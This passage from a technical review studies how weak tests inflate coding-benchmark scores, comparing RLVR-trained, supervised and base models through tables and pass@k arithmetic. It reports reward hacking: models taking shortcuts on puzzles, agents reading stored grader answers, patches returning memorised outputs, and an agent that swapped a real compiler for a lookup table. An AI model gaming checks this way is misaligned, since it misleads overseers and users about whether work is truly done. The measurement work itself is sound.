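Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in eight models that they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. They describe shortcuts as systematic in models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5 and the open Olmo 3 family, but their detailed counts are more mixed. The table shows some of the results for the 250 hardest tasks. The last column adds the shortcuts to the true score, which gives the score that the simple check would give.

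| Model | RLVR | Truly solved | Shortcuts | Score with the simple check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 50% | 1 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 44% | 59 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 23% | 18 | 30.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 3% | 184 | 76.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 4.8% |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 2% |
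| GPT-5 chat | presumed not | 14% | 0 | 14% |
| Ministral 3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | presumed not | 1% | 0 | 1% |

With the simple check, GPT-5 nano would rank first even though it actually solved only 3% of the tasks. The check would inflate its score by 73.6 points, compared with 0.4 for GPT-5. Both models presumably had RLVR, so whether a model has had this kind of training is a poor guide to the size of the error.

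OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail, so whether its models were trained with RLVR is presumed. Several other differences between the models could also explain part of the pattern. Four of the eight models without RLVR belong to the older GPT-4 family, although GPT-5 chat is from the same generation as GPT-5 and took no shortcuts either. The eight also generally wrote much less text before answering. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort over the full set of 1,000 tasks. At low effort it wrote about as much as the Ministral models, which also took none. Writing more isn't enough by itself to produce shortcuts, though, because the two Olmo 3 models wrote more than any of the others and took none.

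The Olmo family allows a closer comparison, because Olmo 3.1 32B had the same setup as Olmo 3 32B but more RLVR. Olmo 3 took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, and Olmo 3.1 took 13. This fits the idea that more training brings out exploits, but the rate is low and this is only one pair of models. Olmo 3.1 was also worse at the easiest tasks, solving 81% of them compared with 99% for Olmo 3.

Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment that avoids these problems. They took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from the stage before RLVR and trained it twice on the train puzzles, for about 500 steps each time. The runs differed only in the reward, which was the simple check in one and the check with renamed trains in the other. They call the starting model a base model, although earlier training on examples and preferences had already taught it to reason step by step.

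In the run with the simple check, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the simple check kept rising while the score on the stricter one leveled off. The gap grew from almost nothing to about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. If a correct answer earns all 10 points and a wrong one earns none, that is an inflation of about 35 percentage points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

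This is strong evidence that rewarding a model for passing a weak check can increase inflation, because the two runs started from the same model and used the same training method. It also helps explain the mixed results for released models. The finished Olmo 3 7B had gone through RLVR on other tasks and took no shortcuts, while a closely related model learned them within 500 steps of training on the leaky check. The reward used in training seems to matter more than whether a model had reinforcement learning.

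The experiment had only one run per check. Its scores come from the training itself, so they don't show whether the habit carries over to other kinds of task. Listing the names also works on every puzzle, whereas most gaps in a coding benchmark's tests can be exploited on only some problems.

### Exploit rates in related models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared released models on tasks for agents that can run commands and edit files, such as processing data, analyzing logs and speeding up programs. Each task left openings for exploits, such as reading answers that the grader had stored nearby or skipping a required step and making up its output. Thaman detected exploits by applying rules to the log of each run. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found 3 false alarms and no missed exploits.

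The most informative pair is DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which were developed from the same base model. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four families of tasks. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if steps of the same task were independent.

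Thaman then looked for the same pattern in other companies' models, comparing one that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning with one that relied on it less.

| Company | Less RL-focused model | Exploit rate | More RL-focused model | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 0.6% | R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9% | o3 | 11.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% |
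| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% |

The direction is the same in all four rows, but only the DeepSeek pair had documentation that Thaman could verify. Even there, the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The Anthropic row is the weakest evidence because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newer model, and its zero could just as well mean that Anthropic had learned to train the habit away. None of the pairs includes a model trained only to predict text.

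Exploits in this benchmark are also distinct from false passes, because hidden checks decided separately whether the final output was correct. A run that copied the right answers counted as both a success and an exploit. R1-Zero succeeded slightly more often than V3 (81.2% against 77.8%) despite its exploits. The exploit rates therefore describe how readily a model takes a shortcut, and the effect on a score depends on the shortcuts available. When Thaman removed most of them by restricting access to files and checking each step, the average exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the success rate hardly changed.

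A model asked to exploit ordinary coding tests can often do so. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The model saw the tests and part of the reference fix. On average over three runs, it found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 57.8% of the tasks. On 21.8% of the tasks, the difference appeared in a case that the bug report described.

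An agent that has learned to exploit gaps in tests should do especially well on tasks whose tests have them. Rajan looked for this in DeepSWE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSWE solved 43% of the 14 tasks that an earlier version of the audit had flagged as exploitable and 29% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and three of the 14 flags later turned out to be wrong. The comparison is too small to show whether DeepSWE had learned to exploit gaps in the tests.

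### Supervised models learn from test-filtered data

So far, supervised models have served as the baseline, but tests often influence their training too. To build a supervised training set, developers commonly have a strong model attempt many tasks and keep the attempts that pass. Any false passes among them become examples for the new model to imitate. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini's exploits got into the data this way because the filter used the same check that the exploits had defeated.

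A model that imitated the kept examples perfectly would produce the same mix of correct programs and false passes as the filter result gives for RLVR with a very weak penalty. In practice, the examples usually come from another model, so the new model learns that model's mix.

Rajan measured how many wrong solutions such data can contain. The coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B was trained on 5,016 recorded attempts to fix bugs, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan extracted the patches, set aside those identical to the reference fix, and compared 873 of the rest with the reference by running both on new inputs. 60.7% of the 873 behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the bug report described.

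A patch can produce a different result and still be correct, for example by returning items in another order when the order doesn't matter. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 19.4% and judged 60 patches to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model reviewed them without seeing the first verdicts. Both models judged the same 6.4% to be wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person labeled these cases, and both reviewers came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

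All the patches had passed, so these figures are estimates of φ. They are slightly too high for the whole data set because Rajan left out the patches that matched the reference fix. Including them would lower the 6.9% to about 6.4%. By the same method, 5.4% of 485 patches were wrong in the data used to train a second agent on R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks. In Open-SWE-Traces, a more recent set from Nvidia, 9 of 384 sampled attempts (2.3%) were wrong, which Rajan considers a lower bound.

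Some of the wrong fixes were clear exploits. One patch in the SWE-agent-LM-32B data detected the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers, and another handled only the exact case that the test checked. Others look like incomplete work, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of 589 components. Rajan doesn't give the share of each kind, so the 6.9% isn't directly comparable with the 1.2% in Countdown-Code, where every bad example was an exploit that worked on any task.

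A supervised model may therefore have already learned from solutions filtered by tests. Comparing such a model with its test-optimized successor measures only what reinforcement learning added, because both scores include any false passes that came from the filtered data. Measuring the full effect of selection by tests would require a baseline trained on data that wasn't filtered by tests.

One experiment comes close to providing such a baseline. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated 5 million programming questions with solutions, and had the model that wrote the solutions also write ten tests for each. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on different selections of 500,000 examples to see which selection gives the best model. They also report scores on the original and extended test suites, so readers can compare how many points each copy loses on the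 stronger tests.

| Training examples | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Points lost | MBPP | MBPP+ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 82.9% | 77.8% | 5.1 | 81.0% | 70.1% | 10.9 |
| Passed all their tests | 83.1% | 78.4% | 4.7 | 81.4% | 70.4% | 11.0 |
| Failed all their tests | 80.0% | 75.3% | 4.7 | 80.1% | 69.8% | 10.3 |

Filtering the training solutions by tests made almost no difference to the points lost. On HumanEval, the loss differed by less than one task between the model trained on randomly selected solutions and the one trained on passing solutions. Even the model trained on solutions that had failed every test lost about as many points as the others.

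The contrast between the selections was weaker than it looks, because the randomly selected solutions already passed 72.4% of their tests on average. Many of the tests were wrong, which is probably why training on solutions that failed every test still produced a good model. A model that writes tests for its own solutions may also repeat its mistakes in the tests. Ahmad and colleagues report one trained model per selection, so chance could hide small effects. None of these models went on to reinforcement learning, which in Countdown-Code made the behavior from fewer than 200 bad examples habitual.

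## What happens to published scores when the tests are made stronger

Many technical reports give a model's scores on both the original and the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of inflation, which can be roughly compared across models at different stages of training. On HumanEval, instruction-tuned models usually lose fewer points on the extended tests than the base models they came from. On MBPP, both lose about the same number of points. However, most of these models had several kinds of training, and part of the loss comes from faults in the extended tests.

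### Ability and the false share of passes

The best-known evidence that more able models have fewer false passes is Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of weaker and stronger models, described earlier. They first posted it in 2024 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The models ranged from older ones such as CodeGen and Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, and included Code Llama, Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command family. They used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

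For each task, they calculated the share of passing programs that also passed the extended tests, then averaged these shares over the tasks. The result is 1 − φ, except that every task counts equally. In a pooled φ, easy tasks count for more because they have more passing programs.

This share rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt, on both benchmarks and across model families. For some of the weaker models, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than an untested program from GPT-4o. The rise was steeper on the tasks with the weakest tests, which made up 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis.

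Much of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because φ falls when a model gets better even if f stays the same, as in the earlier two-model example. Arithmetic can even produce the straight line. In a simplified description of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues divide the tasks into easy ones (58%), which the model solves 87% of the time, and hard ones (42%), which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept 25% of the wrong programs in both groups, so φ is 3.6% on the easy tasks and 62.6% on the hard ones.

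Suppose a better model simply finds more tasks easy. A model that finds 20% of tasks easy would be right 27.8% of the time, with an average φ of 50.8%. One that finds 90% easy would be right 79.6% of the time, with an average φ of 9.5%. Models in between fall on a straight line connecting these two points, even though f is the same for all of them.

### Does f stay constant?

Stroebl and colleagues show most of their results as plots, but *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for three instruction-tuned models, one weak, one middling and one strong, averaged over 64 programs per task. We calculated the last three columns from these scores, assuming the extended suite judges every program correctly.

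| Model | Original | Extended | Points lost | φ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: Mistral 7B | 37.1% | 30.8% | 6.3 | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval: Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 54.9% | 6.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| HumanEval: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0% | 80.1% | 5.9 | 6.9% | 29.6% |
| MBPP: Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 38.0% | 7.1 | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| MBPP: Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 54.5% | 10.0 | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| MBPP: Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.9% | 65.6% | 12.3 | 15.8% | 35.8% |

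On both benchmarks, f was about three times as high for the strongest model as for the weakest. φ still fell on HumanEval because the strongest model wrote so few wrong programs, and it would have fallen further if f had not risen. With Mistral's f of 9.1%, Qwen's φ would have been 2.2% instead of 6.9%. On MBPP the two effects canceled out, so φ was about 16% for all three models, while inflation rose from 7.1 to 12.3 points.

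Stroebl and colleagues found a falling φ on MBPP too. One reason may be that they weighted tasks equally, and another is that they removed 57 tasks with suspect tests. On 28 of these tasks, every program that had passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. They traced most of these failures to a bug in how MBPP+ compares answers that contain large numbers.

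Those 28 tasks are 7.4% of the 378 in the current MBPP+. A strong model that passes the original tests on all 28 would lose 7.4 points on them, while a weak model would lose fewer points because it passes the original tests on fewer of these tasks. Much of the apparent rise in inflation on MBPP could therefore come from faulty tests.

These results don't separate the effect of ability from the effect of training. The models that Stroebl and colleagues tested differ in size, age, data and maker as well as in how they were trained, and the most able ones have generally had the most training after the base stage. They didn't group the models by training method or follow one model through reinforcement learning. A test-optimized model could have more false passes than a supervised model of equal ability without changing the overall trend.

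### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Comparing versions of the same model removes some of these differences. The ideal comparison would score a base model, its supervised version and its test-optimized version on both suites in the same way.

ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) shows why real model families seldom fit this scheme. It has a base model, an instruct model (tuned to follow instructions) and a reasoning model. ByteDance trained the instruct model on example answers and then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better answer was chosen using unit tests, so the instruct model isn't purely supervised. The reasoning model started from the base model, not the instruct model. It was first trained briefly to imitate worked solutions and then trained with GRPO.

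The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) provides the largest set of pairs, with scores for the base and instruct versions of six model sizes. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the instruct versions on millions of examples and then used DPO, ranking answers by test results for short, self-contained programs and by a language model's judgment for more complex ones. The instruct versions therefore had mostly supervised training, with some selection by tests but no reinforcement learning. The bracketed percentages in the table are the loss as a share of the original score. This share is φ if the extended suite is right.

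| Model | HumanEval → HumanEval+ | Points lost | MBPP → MBPP+ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B base | 28.0 → 23.8 | 4.2 (15.0%) | 52.9 → 47.1 | 5.8 (11.0%) |
| 0.5B instruct | 61.6 → 57.3 | 4.3 (7.0%) | 52.4 → 43.7 | 8.7 (16.6%) |
| 1.5B base | 43.9 → 36.6 | 7.3 (16.6%) | 69.2 → 58.6 | 10.6 (15.3%) |
| 1.5B instruct | 70.7 → 66.5 | 4.2 (5.9%) | 69.2 → 59.4 | 9.8 (14.2%) |
| 3B base | 52.4 → 42.7 | 9.7 (18.5%) | 72.2 → 61.4 | 10.8 (15.0%) |
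| 3B instruct | 84.1 → 80.5 | 3.6 (4.3%) | 73.6 → 62.4 | 11.2 (15.2%) |
| 7B base | 61.6 → 53.0 | 8.6 (14.0%) | 76.9 → 62.9 | 14.0 (18.2%) |
| 7B instruct | 88.4 → 84.1 | 4.3 (4.9%) | 83.5 → 71.7 | 11.8 (14.1%) |
| 14B base | 64.0 → 57.9 | 6.1 (9.5%) | 81.0 → 66.7 | 14.3 (17.7%) |
| 14B instruct | 89.6 → 87.2 | 2.4 (2.7%) | 86.2 → 72.8 | 13.4 (15.5%) |
| 32B base | 65.9 → 60.4 | 5.5 (8.3%) | 83.0 → 68.2 | 14.8 (17.8%) |
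| 32B instruct | 92.7 → 87.2 | 5.5 (5.9%) | 90.2 → 75.1 | 15.1 (16.7%) |

On HumanEval, the instruct version lost clearly fewer points at four of the six sizes and about the same number at the other two. Converting the scores back into task counts gives a total of 68 false passes in 984 attempts for the base models and 40 for the instruct models. From base to instruct, average inflation fell from 6.9 to 4.1 points and φ fell from 13.1% to 5.0%, while f rose from 12.7% to 17.8%. For the instruct models' inflation to match the base models', f would have had to reach about 30%. The original tests therefore understated the benefit of the extra training, which was 28.6 points on HumanEval and 31.4 on HumanEval+.

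On MBPP, average inflation was 11.7 points for both base and instruct models. The instruct models led by an average of 3.3 points on the original suite and 3.4 on the extended one.

The same report gives scores for five pairs of DeepSeek-Coder models, each made up of a base model and a version with post-training (any training after the base stage). On HumanEval, the post-trained model lost fewer points than the base model in all five pairs, with differences of 1.2 to 4.9 points. On MBPP, it lost fewer in four of the five, though in one of those the difference was only 0.1 points. The report doesn't describe how DeepSeek trained the models, so these pairs can't show the effect of rewarding test passes either.

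### Models trained with reinforcement learning

Two comparisons come closer to answering the question. The first is in the Qwen report, which also scores GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI trained the o1 models with reinforcement learning but hasn't published exactly what it rewarded in code. The second is between two versions of DiffuCoder, a model that fills in a whole program over several passes instead of writing it from beginning to end. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) gives scores for the instruct version, and *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) scores a version trained with a variant of GRPO, presumably with tests as the reward.

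| Model | HumanEval → HumanEval+ | Points lost | MBPP → MBPP+ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 92.1 → 86.0 | 6.1 (6.6%) | 86.8 → 72.5 | 14.3 (16.5%) |
| o1-preview | 95.1 → 88.4 | 6.7 (7.0%) | 93.4 → 77.8 | 15.6 (16.7%) |
| o1-mini | 97.6 → 90.2 | 7.4 (7.6%) | 93.9 → 78.3 | 15.6 (16.6%) |
| DiffuCoder 7B instruct | 72.0 → 65.2 | 6.8 (9.4%) | 75.1 → 61.9 | 13.2 (17.6%) |
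| DiffuCoder 7B after GRPO | 69.5 → 62.2 | 7.3 (10.5%) | 77.6 → 66.6 | 11.0 (14.2%) |

The o1 models lost slightly more points than GPT-4o on both benchmarks, as we would expect if reinforcement learning increased inflation. But the difference is tiny on HumanEval, where GPT-4o had 10 false passes, o1-preview 11 and o1-mini 12. The o1 models may also differ from GPT-4o in ways other than reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

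With stronger tests, DiffuCoder's score drop was slightly larger after GRPO than before on HumanEval, and smaller on MBPP. The scores before and after GRPO come from different papers with different test setups, which is probably why the HumanEval score is lower after GRPO. This comparison is too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues should provide better evidence. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding only programs that passed every test for their question. GPT-4o-mini wrote the tests, about 16 per question on average, and the team dropped any that a stronger model's solution failed. After 80 training steps, the model's score improved by more than 25% on HumanEval+ and by 6% on MBPP+.

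These scores are from the extended suites, so gaps in the original tests can't explain the gains. Part of the gains may come from the model learning the expected answer format, which a base model often gets wrong. But as with Zhang's held-out scores, gains on the extended suites alone don't show whether inflation changed.

Readers often can't calculate inflation from papers on reinforcement learning, because the papers report scores on either the original test suites or the extended ones, but not both. In the comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the earlier models PPOCoder and StepCoder have scores only on the original suites, and the RLEF models have scores only on the extended ones.

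### How far the tables can be trusted

HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so each is worth 0.6 percentage points. The 7B base model had 14 false passes and its instruct version had 7, a difference that could easily be partly chance. Combining results from the six model sizes helps less than it seems to, because all the models were tested on the same tasks and trained on similar data.

Scores near 100% also make f hard to interpret. A model that passes every original test must have an f of 100% if it makes any mistakes at all. o1-mini failed only 4 HumanEval tasks on the original tests and 16 on the extended ones, so its f is 12 out of 16, or 75%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two models make different kinds of mistakes. Once scores are this high, the loss mostly measures how many tasks the model gets wrong on the extended suite.

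Faults in the extended tests affect the same strong models most. On MBPP, o1-mini lost 59 tasks. If it passed the original tests on all 28 tasks that Stroebl and colleagues removed, those tasks account for almost half of its loss. Zhang similarly found that only about half of the apparent false passes in training runs on MBPP were verifiably wrong.

The MBPP scores in the Qwen report also seem to come from two releases of MBPP+, an older one with 399 tasks and a newer one with 378, after 21 broken tasks were removed. The 1.5B models' scores match a whole number of tasks out of 399 but not out of 378, and the reverse is true of the 14B instruct model's MBPP+ score. The 32B base model appears to have been tested on the older set and its instruct version on the newer one. The removed tasks were about 5% of the older set, and the base and instruct versions of each Qwen model differ by at most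 2.9 points in how much their MBPP scores fall under the stronger tests. The MBPP columns are therefore good evidence against a very large change in inflation, but they can't reveal a small one.

The same model can lose different amounts on HumanEval+ when prompts and software differ. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct lost 3.1 points in the Qwen report and 6.7 in *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation*. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct lost 7.4 and 5.3, so the second setup wasn't consistently harsher. These differences are as large as most of those between base and instruct models. Scores also depend on sampling. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 91.5% on HumanEval when Zeng and colleagues took its single most likely program for each task, but averaged 86.0% over 64 random samples.

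Test tasks may have leaked into the training data. The Qwen team removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with the benchmarks, but a reworded copy of a task could survive this filter. A model that has memorized a correct solution passes both suites, so such leaks raise both scores and make the loss smaller. Memorizing one of the faulty reference solutions that Liu and colleagues found in HumanEval makes the loss larger.

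The smallest Qwen model's HumanEval score rose from 28.0% to 61.6% after instruction tuning, while its MBPP score fell slightly. Training data that resembled HumanEval could explain this, but so could a change of prompt. If the training data is the explanation, the instruct models' smaller drop on HumanEval under stronger tests is partly due to training on similar tasks.

### Before and after reinforcement learning in 2022

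An early experiment, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used tests that the model could see and tests that it couldn't. It trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. The model first learned to imitate correct solutions, and this supervised training continued when reinforcement learning was added. Reinforcement learning gave the model +1 for a program that passed every test, −0.3 for one that ran but failed a test, −0.6 for one that crashed and −1 for one that didn't compile.

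Le and colleagues generated 200 programs for each held-out problem with a supervised model and with one trained by reinforcement learning to pass tests. They ran the programs on the example tests in the problem description and on the hidden tests used for scoring. Reinforcement learning increased the pass rate on both kinds of test, most clearly on the easiest problems. Both models did considerably better on the example tests than on the hidden tests, and Le and colleagues mention false passes on the example tests as a limitation of their method.

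The improvement on the hidden tests shows that the model hadn't merely learned to pass the examples. But the paper compares the two kinds of test in a chart without stating how much each pass rate rose, so it's unclear from the text whether the gap between them widened. The models were very weak by current standards. In a separate comparison, the supervised model solved 2.0% of the problems on its first attempt and the test-optimized model solved 2.2%.

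### Large programs and weaker agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison under conditions closer to current use. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked within a fixed number of steps. Each visible test checks one feature, and the hidden tests check combinations of those features. For a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query.

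SpecBench's main measure is the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. Inflation, as defined earlier, instead counts whole programs as right or wrong. A database that passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 points on SpecBench's measure, but counts as only one wrong program when measuring inflation.

Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues call these models smaller, although they plot scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rather than model size. SpecBench varies the model, the task and the software around the model, but it doesn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so the weaker models' larger gaps can't be attributed to how they were trained.

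The link between the gap and ability is also partly arithmetic, as it was for HumanEval. If every model passes close to 100% of the visible tests, the gap is close to 100% minus the hidden score, so finding larger gaps in weaker models is nearly the same as finding that they do worse on the hidden tests. The hidden tests are also harder because they require features to work together, so a gap can reflect a lack of skill as well as a program written to suit the visible tests.

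Larger programs had larger gaps. According to the paper's summary, the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. In the detailed results, the figure is about 27 and applies to the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21 (1 would be a perfect fit). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

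Deliberate exploits were rare. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table-based version because it had the higher visible score. Selecting programs by their test scores can therefore favor a false solution even when the model isn't being trained.

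More often, the agent built each feature separately and never made the features work together. Zhao and colleagues tried to correct this by adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

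## Why drawing many samples can favour the base model

Most of the scores so far come from one program per task, but researchers also often sample many and count the task as solved if any of them passes. Each extra sample is another chance for a false pass, and a model that writes more varied programs will hit more of the gaps in the tests. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's programs less varied. Weak tests can therefore inflate the trained model's score more with one sample but the base model's score more with a hundred.

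### How pass@k works

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. If each program for a task passes with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, gave the standard way to estimate it. One samples n programs for the task, with n at least as large as k, counts the c programs that pass, and calculates

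pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. The fraction is the share of sets of k programs that contain no passing program. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Putting the observed pass rate, c/n, into the simpler formula gives a result that is too low on average. If 2 of 200 programs pass, the simpler formula gives a pass@100 of 63.4% and the standard estimator gives 75.1%. The standard estimator corrects only for the limited number of samples, so the 2 passing programs still count as correct even if they are wrong.

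Pass@k rewards variety, because a hundred copies of one program are no more likely to pass than a single copy. Raising a model's temperature makes its choices more random. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8.

### How false passes accumulate

Suppose a model never solves a task, but 1% of its programs are false passes. The chance that the benchmark records a success is 1% at k = 1, 9.6% at k = 10, 63% at k = 100 and 92% at k = 256. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warned that imperfect unit tests cause errors of this kind.

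The outcome is different if the model can also solve the task. Let a be the chance that a program is correct and b the chance that it is a false pass. The inflation of pass@k on that task is

(1 − a)^k − (1 − a − b)^k

With a = 2% and b = 1%, the inflation is 1 point at k = 1, about 15 points at k = 40 and only 0.5 points at k = 256. By k = 256, the model has almost certainly also produced a correct program, so the task is rightly counted as solved. At large k, the remaining inflation comes from tasks that the model hardly ever solves.

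Inflation also depends on how the false passes are spread over tasks. The table shows it for three imaginary models on 100 tasks that none of them ever solves.

| k | False passes: 1% on every task | 50% on 2 tasks, none elsewhere | 100% on 5 tasks, none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 9.6 points | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 63.4 points | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |
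| 256 | 92.4 points | 2.0 points | 5.0 points |

The model with a 1% false-pass rate on every task and the model with a 50% rate on two tasks write false passes equally often, yet at k = 100 the first model's score is inflated about 30 times as much as the second's. The model with a 100% rate on five tasks writes false passes five times as often as either, and its score is the most inflated up to k = 5. From k = 6 onward, the 1% model's score is the most inflated.

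A test-optimized model should be closer to the table's concentrated cases, since the reward shifts probability toward programs that already pass. A base model should be closer to the even case, but it can't match it fully, because a false pass requires a gap in the task's tests. Zhang found that false passes were concentrated on a minority of tasks, but larger samples exposed gaps on more tasks, and a large k would do the same.

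Pass@k also overstates what a user gets from repeated sampling. Someone who samples until a program passes gets a wrong program with probability φ, however many attempts that takes. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a strong model's first attempt is more likely to be correct than a weak model's passing program, resampling the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy.

### HumanEval scores at larger k

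In the EvalPlus experiments, the extended tests lowered scores by up to 19.3% at pass@1, 24.9% at pass@10 and 28.9% at pass@100. These are the largest relative drops Liu and colleagues report among 26 models, so they don't describe a typical model. Individual models' scores follow two patterns. The table gives scores on the original and extended tests, with the points lost in brackets.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
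|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.4 → 62.5 (6.9) | 88.6 → 82.1 (6.5) | 94.0 → 91.1 (2.9) |
| CodeLlama 34B | 52.0 → 43.1 (8.9) | 82.4 → 73.7 (8.7) | 95.0 → 89.4 (5.6) |
| StarCoder 15B | 32.2 → 27.8 (4.4) | 56.7 → 50.3 (6.4) | 84.2 → 75.4 (8.8) |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.2 → 27.2 (5.0) | 56.0 → 48.4 (7.6) | 81.5 → 71.4 (10.1) |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.4 → 15.1 (3.3) | 39.8 → 34.8 (5.0) | 66.8 → 55.8 (11.0) |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3 → 9.5 (1.8) | 17.7 → 15.2 (2.5) | 31.8 → 25.9 (5.9) |

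As k grew, the weaker models lost more points and the stronger ones lost fewer, which the formula for a and b predicts. With 100 samples, ChatGPT and CodeLlama find a correct program for nearly every task, so there are few tasks where a false pass can affect the score. CodeGen 2B still fails to solve almost half of the tasks.

Weak tests can therefore overstate a model's lead at one value of k and understate it at another. At k = 1, CodeLlama's lead over StarCoder shrinks from 19.8 points on the original tests to 15.3 on the extended tests. At k = 100, it grows from 10.8 points to 14.0.

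ChatGPT leads CodeLlama 34B at k = 1 on both suites. At k = 100, CodeLlama overtakes it on the original tests, 95.0% to 94.0%, but stays behind on the extended ones, 89.4% to 91.1%. CodeLlama 34B here appears to be a base model, and ChatGPT had extensive further training, so the weak tests made it look as if a base model overtakes a more heavily trained one at large k. This is only an illustration, because the differences amount to two or three tasks, the models come from different companies, and ChatGPT's best-known further training used human ratings rather than test results.

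### The finding that base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison at large k. It tested models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models caught up and overtook them as k grew, often when k was in the tens or hundreds. The team concluded that RLVR mainly helps a model find, in fewer samples, solutions it could already find, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

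Their main coding experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Code-R1 project, trained for 832 steps on about 12,000 programming problems. The "base" model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which was already instruction-tuned. They tested both models on LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A second comparison, on LiveCodeBench only, was between DeepCoder-14B and its starting model, which had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Neither pair includes a model trained only to predict text.

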